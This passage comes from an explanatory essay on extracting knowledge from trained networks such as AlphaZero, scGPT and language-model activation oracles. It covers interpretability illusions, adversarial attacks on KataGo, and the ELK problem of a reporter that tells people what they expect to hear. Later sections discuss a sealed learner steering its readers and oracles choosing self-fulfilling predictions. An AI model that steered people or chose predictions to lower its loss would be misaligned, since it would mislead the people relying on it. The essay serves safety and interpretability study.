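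Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues assumed that it often prefers a continuation because some concept is more present there than in the alternatives. They therefore looked for the vector that solves this problem:

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a worse one. The minimization pushes most of the vector's entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple. A vector of all zeros meets the conditions trivially, so the search has to exclude it. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

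The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late by selecting positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. The search produced many vectors, most of them useless for teaching, so they applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

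The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if they could rebuild it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors.

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts. They first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept.

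| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster played a natural bishop move to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later in a position where the sacrifice would otherwise lose. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but giving up the queen for a slow, long-term advantage goes against what players learn.

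Overall, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. With the larger standard error, the gain would still exceed what chance would normally produce, but by much less.

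The grandmasters also had no comparison group. The AI student was compared with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero games to see whether that helped just as much. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training might simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely because the players already do that professionally. They call the study a proof of concept.

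Nobody chose these concepts in advance, unlike in the earlier work with probes. But the researchers did choose which layers to search and what kind of pattern counted as a concept, and their filters removed nearly everything the search found. The grandmasters would never have seen a concept that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form than a single vector.

The grandmasters learned from what AlphaZero did as well as from what was inside it. The vectors determined which positions belonged together, but AlphaZero's search supplied the answers the grandmasters studied. A strict microscope wouldn't supply answers. AlphaZero also isn't a quarantined learner, because it was trained by playing and winning.

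The grandmasters never got an explanation either, only examples from which they worked out what they could. The researchers wrote descriptions of some concepts afterward, but warned that these might not capture them fully. People can therefore learn something from a network that nobody can put into words. In chess this does little harm, because players can test a plan by playing it. A doctor who had learned to recognize a disease this way would struggle to tell colleagues exactly what to check.

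### An algorithm from a cell model

Distillation can also copy part of the network itself. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this with scGPT, a model trained on the gene activity of individual cells. Kendiukhov found that scGPT's weights arrange blood and immune cells in a branching shape that follows the stages by which stem cells develop into red blood cells, T cells and other kinds, and turned that arrangement into a stand-alone program.

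The program works in three stages:

1. It takes certain weight matrices directly from scGPT, applies the early, middle and late ones to a cell's gene activity, and records how the result changes from one group of layers to the next. This stage involves no new training.
2. A small trained adaptor reduces this record to ten numbers. Its training pushes the distance between two types of cell to match the number of developmental steps between them, according to a chart made by biologists.
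3. An even smaller model uses the ten numbers for a particular task, such as telling two kinds of T cell apart.

Kendiukhov set numerical standards in advance, then had one AI propose and test hypotheses about what scGPT might encode while another tried to reject them. The AIs went through dozens of hypotheses before one, about blood development, passed. Kendiukhov then designed the later tests by hand. The search put another AI between the learner and the people who use its knowledge, and that AI chose what they would look at.

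The program did well on a set of 564,253 cells that were not used in its training, but it failed on a smaller set from lung tissue. In a comparison with standard methods, its best result was in ordering cells by maturity, where its average correlation with the accepted order was 0.439. Palantir, the next best method, reached 0.331. The program was also best at separating some closely related cell types, but a simple model using raw gene activity was slightly better at identifying a cell's exact stage.

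The comparison on maturity isn't quite fair, because Kendiukhov trained the adaptor on distances from the biologists' chart and then measured success against an order taken from the same kind of chart. Palantir infers the order from gene activity without learning the chart first. Some of the program's lead may therefore come from the biologists' chart and not from scGPT.

A comparison with an ordinary network gives a better idea of what scGPT contributed. Kendiukhov trained the network directly on gene activity, without using scGPT. It scored 0.828 at telling two kinds of T cell apart, on the same scale as the Alzheimer's scores, while the extracted program scored 0.856. But the ordinary network was better at identifying stages. So scGPT's weights seem to contain something that is hard to learn from the raw data, though the advantage is modest.

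The branches match the established account of how blood develops, so the study produced a better tool for a known task but no new biology. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for this kind of result, except that Kendiukhov's program comes without a proof.

Kendiukhov's work also shows that making an extracted algorithm readable can make it perform worse. Kendiukhov could shrink the copied weights from 17.5 megabytes to 5.9 without a significant loss. A version of about 0.12 megabytes was small enough to inspect gene by gene, but it performed no better than the standard methods. A medium-sized version depended on many small components that were hard to interpret. When Kendiukhov removed its components one at a time, four of them accounted for two-thirds of the total damage, but keeping only those four lowered accuracy at assigning cells to the main branches from 0.82 to 0.57.

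### Language models that read activations

All of these methods leave people with numbers to interpret. A newer approach trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model an activation oracle. Unlike an oracle AI, which answers questions about the world, it answers questions about the inside of a network.

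An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The user writes a question that contains placeholder symbols, and the program adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at those places:

new activation = h + ‖h‖ × (v / ‖v‖)

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and v is the activation taken from the other model. Scaling v to the same length as h gives the two equal weight.

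Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions the original model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to guess the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

They then tested the oracle on 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In another test, they trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as that person's favorite food. It answered correctly about 14 percent of the time for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

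The tests were hard and guessing would have scored much lower, so the low scores are less of a problem than they seem. A bigger problem is that nothing in the oracle's answers shows which ones are guesses. Karvonen and colleagues could grade the answers because they had planted the correct ones, but nobody can do that with a learner that knows something new.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training questions and fed the oracle activations from several layers at once. On their own set of tests, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. They also filtered out guesses by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent, but only about a fifth of the cases still had an answer. The filter can't catch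 a mistake that the oracle makes every time, or a blind spot for a particular concept, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates.

Anthropic (2026) tried to avoid the need for known answers with a method called natural language autoencoders. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *Natural language autoencoders* explains that a description cannot be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. The method helped Anthropic find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

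But a description can help rebuild an activation without being true. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and longer training doesn't reduce how often this happens.

Much of these tools' output may come from their own training data. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tests this with a system that involves no training. The system stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, with the text around each one. Given a new activation, an AI agent looks up similar ones, guesses what their texts have in common, subtracts that theme and searches again. This method found more of the main concepts in test passages than either a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. The paper concludes that the trained tools do not yet produce insights beyond what people could look up in the data.

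Their own system has the same limitation. At first it did badly on summaries of bills in Congress because its database contained few legal documents, and it improved when they added some. That fix won't work if the learner has discovered something nobody has written about, because there are no documents to add.

These tools can also weaken a quarantine. If the institute sealed a language model to stop it talking to anyone, training a copy of it to answer questions would undo much of that precaution. The institute could use a different model as the reader, but Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models can. The blood model doesn't raise this problem because it contains no language. To get English out of it, someone would have to train a separate model on activations paired with correct descriptions, which would have to come from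 people.

### A mixed record

Filan wrote that nobody seemed to have learned anything new about Go by looking inside a Go program, although researchers had by then published at least two attempts to visualize such programs. He also argued that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to find. For example, people easily understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring of a brain. The AlphaZero study comes closest to answering Filan, but it concerns a different game and relied heavily on the program's moves.

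*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews attempts to learn science from the insides of networks and reports mixed success. Sparse autoencoders find meaningful features in models trained on proteins, such as the places where other molecules attach, but biologists already knew about these. One investigation of single-cell models, including scGPT, found patterns that show which genes tend to be active together but not which genes control others. Similarly, an earlier study cited by Kendiukhov extracted more than 107,000 features from two such models, but only 6.2 percent of the proteins that switch genes on and off showed a response specific to the genes they control.

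In the starkest case Posner and colleagues cite, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the orbits of planets, then examined what the networks had learned. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers found no sign that the networks had worked out Newton's laws. If the networks hadn't, even perfect inspection would find no law of gravity in them. Posner and colleagues conclude that people who inspect a model learn about the model and not about the world, and that networks will have to be built differently if people want explanations from them. They are proposing such a design themselves, so they have some reason to stress the failures.

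How much this matters depends on what people want to learn. A hospital can screen patients with a marker that reliably accompanies a disease, even if nobody knows why, and a network that has learned only correlations might find such a marker. A company developing a drug needs to know what causes the disease. If the blood model has learned that a protein rises before symptoms appear, but nothing about what the protein does, the company can't use any extraction tool to find out from the model whether blocking the protein would help.

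## How extraction can return false knowledge that no one intended

The knowledge people extract from a learner may also be false, even if nothing and nobody is trying to mislead them. Suppose the institute's extraction tool ranks one protein first, the scientists announce it as a new disease marker, and the marker then fails in new blood samples from other hospitals. The error could have come from any of three places.

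The learner may have been wrong about the world (a learner error). Perhaps a failed freezer had made the protein look like a sign of disease. The network did rely on the protein, and the tool reported this accurately.

A tool error is also possible. In that case, the network relied on signs of age, but the tool wrongly reported that it relied on the protein, because the protein rises with age.

Or the scientists may have misunderstood a correct result, which is a reading error. The tool's output showed that the protein mattered only in donors over 70, but the scientists announced it as a marker for everyone.

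A better tool would not fix the freezer, and better blood samples would not stop people from misunderstanding the results.

### When the learner is wrong

A network can predict very well without having learned what people assume it has. This happened in the study of planetary orbits that Posner and colleagues cite, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

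The researchers then retrained the network slightly so that it would output the force on a planet instead of the planet's next position. By Newton's law, this force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

A network that had learned the law of gravity should learn the new task from a few examples, but this one did badly, even on our own solar system. The researchers then retrained it on 10,000 more systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the program didn't cause the wrong formulas.

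A follow-up study helps explain the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network had learned this only roughly, so it couldn't calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

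Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, with some noise added. What they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, the reverse was true. The first network had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second something like Newton's account of them in terms of force.

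The network that resembled Kepler also made better long-range predictions, so anyone choosing a learner by its accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less well. Planets do move in ellipses, so that network wasn't wrong, but a physicist hoping to extract a law of gravity from it would not have found one. As with any probe, the researchers also had to know what to look for.

The blood model could have a similar gap. It might predict the disease accurately by using a different shortcut for each hospital, and contain nothing that would hold at a new hospital.

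A learner can also be confidently wrong about a subject it otherwise understands very well. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to exploit its weaknesses. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often lowers its estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

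A perfectly faithful tool would have extracted a confident but false judgment of such a position from KataGo. People would have had little reason to doubt it, because players had used KataGo to analyze their games since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited this weakness.

More computation didn't remove the weakness. The attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Checking KataGo against another program wouldn't have been reliable either. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's method from the game records and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another leading program. Other people have since used it to beat several more programs. Similarly, if the institute checked the blood model against another network trained on the same samples, both might have learned the same mistake.

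KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost never won, but after further training it found a variation of the trick and won 47 percent of its games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

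- Adding more practice positions. A newly trained attacker won 91 percent of games against a version from December 2023 by using a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Another attacker still won with rings.
- Training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81 percent of its games, after using less than 5 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defender.
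- Replacing KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This program fell for the rings too.

The third result suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against itself. Rings are rare in such games, so the program gets little experience of them.

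Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that alternates between the two types (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024). On 24 games from the original attack, it reduced the attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 percent. But the defended programs that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well against old attacks, and lost only when someone trained a new attack.

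### When the tool is wrong about the learner

An interpretability illusion is a result that seems to reveal something about a network but comes from the data, the tool or the choice of examples. Suppose one feature of the blood model responds most strongly to 20 donors, all smokers, and a little less strongly to thousands of non-smokers with kidney disease. An analyst who looked only at those 20 donors might reasonably call it the smoking feature.

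People can find a theme in almost any handful of examples, so one way to judge an extraction tool is to try it on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized networks. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge which words in other passages activated the feature. For the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced every word of the input with fresh noise.

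The random networks had describable features because the text has structure. A rare word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights turn that list into a recognizable pattern. An autoencoder can find the pattern, and the description of it may be correct, even though the pattern comes from the text and the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using entropy:

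entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here each p is one word's share of the feature's total activity. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, as we would expect if those features represented more abstract ideas. In random networks, features mostly continued to respond to only one or a few words.

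An untrained copy of the blood model would probably contain traces of age and kidney function too, because the measurements do. If the scientists find a kidney feature in the trained model, they should check whether the untrained copy has one before concluding that training produced it.

Another way to test a tool is to give it a problem with a known answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover the features. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which would normally look like a good result. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.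 That is a serious weakness if the institute is looking for an early sign that appears in only a few donors.

The researchers also tested autoencoders on real language models. They fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest as usual. These handicapped versions did almost as well as ordinary ones on four standard tests:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
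| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Features that can be described in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the network's output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Ordinary autoencoders may still find real features, but high scores on these tests are little evidence that they do. The last row is the most worrying, because changing a feature and observing the effect on the output should be better evidence than correlation.

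Goodfire's Alzheimer's result is less vulnerable to this problem, because its final formula's score doesn't depend on whether the autoencoder described the network correctly.

Even the way analysts score features can create an illusion. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a problem with a natural measure of how closely a feature is tied to a word, namely how much more common the word is when the feature is active. Suppose a text has N words, a feature is active at f of them, and these include all k occurrences of some rare word. The score is then:

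(k / f) ÷ (k / N) = N / f

The k cancels out, so the score is the same whether the word occurred fifty times or once. If the scientists used this measure on 10,000 donors, a feature active in ten of them would score 1,000 for any trait that one of those ten had and no other donor did. Almost everyone has some unusual trait, so nearly every such feature would seem to be an excellent detector of some trait.

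The same study compares features with random directions in the network's activations, and it selects features on one part of the data and tests them on another. The institute could do both. It could also shuffle the diagnoses among the donors, train a new network on the shuffled records and run the tool on that network. If the resulting list of markers looked just as convincing, the scientists would know not to trust the original list. However, a tool can pass such checks and still be wrong, which is the point of the study's title.

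### When people misread the tool

People have to interpret even an accurate tool's output, and they can be confident about features they have misunderstood. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with 377 people and six image-processing networks. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, with the relevant areas highlighted, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new image. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

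Participants were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68. But they were worse at locating its features than those of any other network, and agreed least about what the features meant. The differences in confidence were small (the lowest average was 3.38), and the participants were members of the public, so specialists might do better. Still, a scientist's confidence that they understand a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

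Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test of understanding. In that test, people see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images would activate it. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. People should then have been right half the time, but for one network they were right 60 percent of the time. They could apparently work out what the feature *wasn't* and choose the other image.

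This changed the result of an earlier comparison. One network had scored 83 percent and another 80 percent, so the first seemed easier to understand. But the first score was 23 points above what people scored with uninformative images, and the second was 27 points above.

For the blood model, the easiest mistake is to treat a fact about the network as a fact about disease. "The network relies on this protein" can become "this protein predicts the disease" in a summary, and "this protein causes the disease" in a newspaper. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, call it an error to treat a model's confident prediction as an observed fact. They want AI systems to store each piece of knowledge together with the conditions under which it holds, where it came from, and whether someone observed it or inferred it. If the scientists had read such a record, they would have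 been reminded that their marker applied only to donors over 70.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

To avoid misreading a complicated output, the scientists might train a tool to answer plain questions about what the learner knows. But the tool can be wrong in a new way, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

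"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's locks and other machinery, and part of the AI is a predictor that forecasts what the security camera will show after any series of actions. People watch the forecasts and choose actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft and the picture, even though people watching the forecast would see only what looks like the diamond in its place.

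The predictor may therefore contain the information they need even though the video doesn't show it. The obvious solution is to train a second network, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for cases they understand and hope the reporter will also be right about cases they don't.

But two different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. They agree whenever people judge the situation correctly. When the thief fools the camera, the first reporter says the diamond is gone, and the second says it is still there.

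Training can even favor the wrong reporter. Suppose the institute's data includes a temperature log for every freezer, and the blood model has learned the chemical signs of thawing. The scientists train a reporter to answer whether a sample has ever thawed, using 1,000 samples that staff labeled by checking the logs. Ten of these thawed in a freezer whose thermometer was stuck, so staff labeled them "never thawed." A reporter that truthfully translated the model's knowledge would match only 990 labels, so gradient descent would push toward one that predicted what the staff would believe, which would match all 1,000.

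Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to rule out the second reporter, and looked for a case where each one would fail. For example, developers could favor reporters that need less computation, since imitating human reasoning may take a lot of computation. But if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could take even more. Their standard is demanding, because a method fails if it breaks in any plausible case. An institute might accept a method that usually works, if it had another way to catch the failures.

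Neither network needs a goal for this to happen. The predictor is right about the diamond, and the reporter does what its training rewarded. The resulting errors are especially hard to notice because the reporter's answers match what people would have believed without it.

One response is to avoid human labels altogether. Burns and colleagues proposed searching a language model's activations for a direction that behaves logically, as truth does. If a model thinks the answer to "Are cats mammals?" is yes, it should also think that "no" is wrong. Their method adds each answer to the question, and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ that minimize

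(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes assigning 50 percent to everything. The early results were promising.

Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) showed what was wrong with the idea in experiments summarized in the talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They added a random opinion from a character called Alice to each of a set of film reviews, so her opinion was unrelated to whether the review was positive. Alice's opinion stood out in the activations much more than the review's did. In another test, Alice was an anti-capitalist who always gave wrong answers about companies but was right about everything else. About half of the probes learned to report Alice's answers instead of the true ones.

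The formula can't prevent this, because "Alice thinks so" is either true or false, just like "this is correct," and so passes the same logical test. In the blood model, "the donor is a woman" or "the sample came from the old freezer" would also pass.

The tools of 2025 and 2026 that answer in ordinary language share some of these problems. Activation oracles, like the reporter, learn from questions with known answers, although many of those answers come from the texts rather than from human judgment. Keeping only the answers that an oracle repeats rewards consistency, as the test of logic does, and Alice was perfectly consistent. Natural language autoencoders train without labels but can still produce false statements.

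These tools can recover some hidden knowledge, such as the secret words in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, but the researchers in those tests already knew the answers. In the hard case of the diamond example, the people asking don't know the answer, and everything they can see points to the wrong one.

### Why a false finding is weak evidence of intent

The Go program KataGo plays brilliantly in almost every position but fails badly in one unusual kind, where it keeps estimating that it will win until it's too late to recover. No one planted this weakness, and KataGo certainly wasn't trying to lose, but a suspicious investigator could easily mistake the flaw for sabotage.

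How much a false marker should worry the scientists depends on how often honest learners and tools produce one. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 sealed learners steer their readers, and 60 percent of those 10 put a false marker at the top of the list. Of the other 990, 30 percent also put a false marker there, through ordinary error. That makes 6 false markers from learners that steer and 297 from ordinary error. Finding a false marker should therefore raise the scientists' estimate of the probability of steering from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

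Even several errors in the same direction wouldn't show that the learner was steering its readers, since a thermometer that reads two degrees high produces those too. The scientists would need evidence beyond the errors themselves that the errors depended on what people would do about them. A learner that did steer its readers would be hard to catch by its mistakes, because a bad freezer or a weak tool would usually be the more likely explanation for each one.

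## Predictions that change what they predict

New blood samples from other hospitals can expose a false marker, but only if those hospitals behave as they did before. Once the scientists announce the marker, doctors may treat the people who have it or test them more often, and either response would change who gets a diagnosis. Researchers call a prediction performative when people act on it and thereby change the probability of what it predicts.

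*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives everyday examples. A navigation app tells everyone leaving a concert that a back road is fastest, so they all take it and it jams. A bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. Some American school districts predict which students won't graduate so that schools can help them, and everyone hopes those predictions turn out wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that predictions change outcomes whenever a model makes them about people.

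The more awkward cases are those in which several different predictions would all come true.

### When several answers are correct

Suppose a founder asks an oracle AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer too. After a high number they put in money and everyone works harder, and after a low one they drift away. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, uses this example to ask what the oracle should say. An answer p still holds after people have heard it only if

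P(success | the oracle announces p) = p

Such an answer is self-consistent, or a fixed point. In Heitzig's example there are three of them: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig gives a formula for the founder's real chance of success after any announcement p:

g(p) = p − (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(25p/12 + 25/36)

At each of the three answers, one of the brackets is zero, so g(p) = p and the announcement is correct. Any other number is wrong as soon as people hear it. If the oracle announces 0.4, the real chance falls to 0.31. If it corrects itself to 0.31, the chance falls to 0.23, and further corrections lead down to 0.1. Starting from 0.85, they lead up to 0.9 instead. The answer 0.8 is also correct but unstable, because after even a tiny deviation the corrections move toward 0.1 or 0.9.

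Economists have known since the 1950s that a correct public prediction usually exists. There must be at least one if small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the result. But there can be several, and an instruction to be accurate doesn't determine which one the oracle announces. Before it answers, 0.9 is no more accurate than 0.1 for the startup, because the founder's chance will match whichever of the two it announces. The answer must then depend on something else, perhaps a starting guess or a preference that nobody knows about, and it will affect the founder's life in a way she didn't ask for.

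Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use its choice of which prediction to give, but doesn't object to the influence itself, because people consult an oracle to be influenced by what they learn.

Scoring the oracle for accuracy makes this worse. With the −log *p* loss used to train the blood model, announcing 0.1 or 0.9 gives an average loss of about 0.33, and announcing 0.8 gives 0.50. The more certain futures are easier to predict, so announcing them gives a lower loss. The oracle can lower its loss further by being slightly wrong. If it announces 0.97, the startup succeeds with probability 0.94, and the average loss is 0.23.

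*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem extends beyond one formula. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction is almost never self-consistent. For questions with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules bring it as close to self-consistency as desired, but they still favor some self-consistent predictions over others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee that closeness.

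### What training rewards

All of this assumes an oracle that searches for the best-scoring announcement. Whether training would produce such an oracle depends on whether any part of the training process compares the results of different announcements.

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that predicts whatever people ask about. The story set off a long argument over whether such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default it wouldn't, because it would have no reason to treat itself differently from anything else in the world it was modeling. Hubinger disagreed, arguing that training favors simple models, and that a model that has to represent its own predictions would be simpler if it reused the machinery it already uses to predict.

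In comments there, Demski distinguishes a tendency toward self-fulfilling prophecies from a strategy of picking the ones that reduce error. The tendency can arise without the strategy. For example, someone might often do what the machine predicts and keep asking it what they will do next. Their behavior becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions reinforce it, even though neither the person nor the machine is looking for a self-fulfilling prophecy.

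Byrnes, who proposed the underground bunker, worried about behavior closer to strategy. Suppose engineers ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising solar cell material is ...", then train it on journal articles about the material it names. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, a system that looks ahead might name hematite because its answer and the articles that follow would together contain fewer surprises.

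One reader replied that gradient descent doesn't reward this. If a system predicts a law about potatoes and the law in the text is about corn, training makes "corn" more likely and "potatoes" less likely. Training never compares what would happen after one guess with what would happen after the other. Byrnes accepted that the hematite answer would be a reasoning error, since the system should have revised its expectations about the articles instead of its answer. But he still thought that a system relying on rough rules of thumb might make that error, and that nobody knew how to guarantee it wouldn't.

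Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether very small learners would make predictions that change what they later have to predict. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B. Each averages zero, so the best guess for both on any single turn is zero. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero on the next turn. Suppose A's usual variation adds an average of 1 point of squared error per turn. Guessing just over 0.5 for B then adds about 0.25 points to the expected error now and removes 1 point on the next turn.

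Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never moved their guess about B away from zero to reduce their error on A a turn later. B averages zero whatever the learner guesses, so every correction to that guess pushes it back toward zero. No correction connects the lower error on A to the earlier guess about B.

Learners trained with population-based training often did take it. This method trains many copies of a learner and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A copy that happens to guess high for B makes A easy to predict, so it scores well and gets copied. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failures more common. The researchers had changed only how they chose which learners to keep, not how they scored them.

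A learner can also fail without selection between copies. In a second test, the learner could "cooperate," which lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point on the next turn. Its designers had designed it to maximize only the current turn's reward, so it should never have cooperated. But a simple method that estimates the average reward of each action cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The learner mostly repeated its previous action, so it usually cooperated right after cooperating, and it counted the delayed point from the first time as part of the reward for the second.

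Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations change what readers like and which readers stay. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests shift faster and further. The researchers had built that drift into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how real readers behave. As a fix, they proposed rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner acts to improve later results, another learner gets the benefit. This worked well in the two small tests but not on the news site.

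### Two rounds of blood samples

A single training run on the institute's old records doesn't reward influence, because the donors fell ill or stayed well decades ago and the network's outputs can't change that. Even population-based training wouldn't reward influence here, because no copy could make its own test easier. In a comment on John_Maxwell's post, Lukas Finnveden expected training to find self-fulfilling answers eventually if a model's predictions affected the data it was scored on. But Finnveden thought that a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way.

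Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained entirely on historical data might generalize badly when used where it can tell that its answers matter. For this to happen, the model would need something like an aim to score well.

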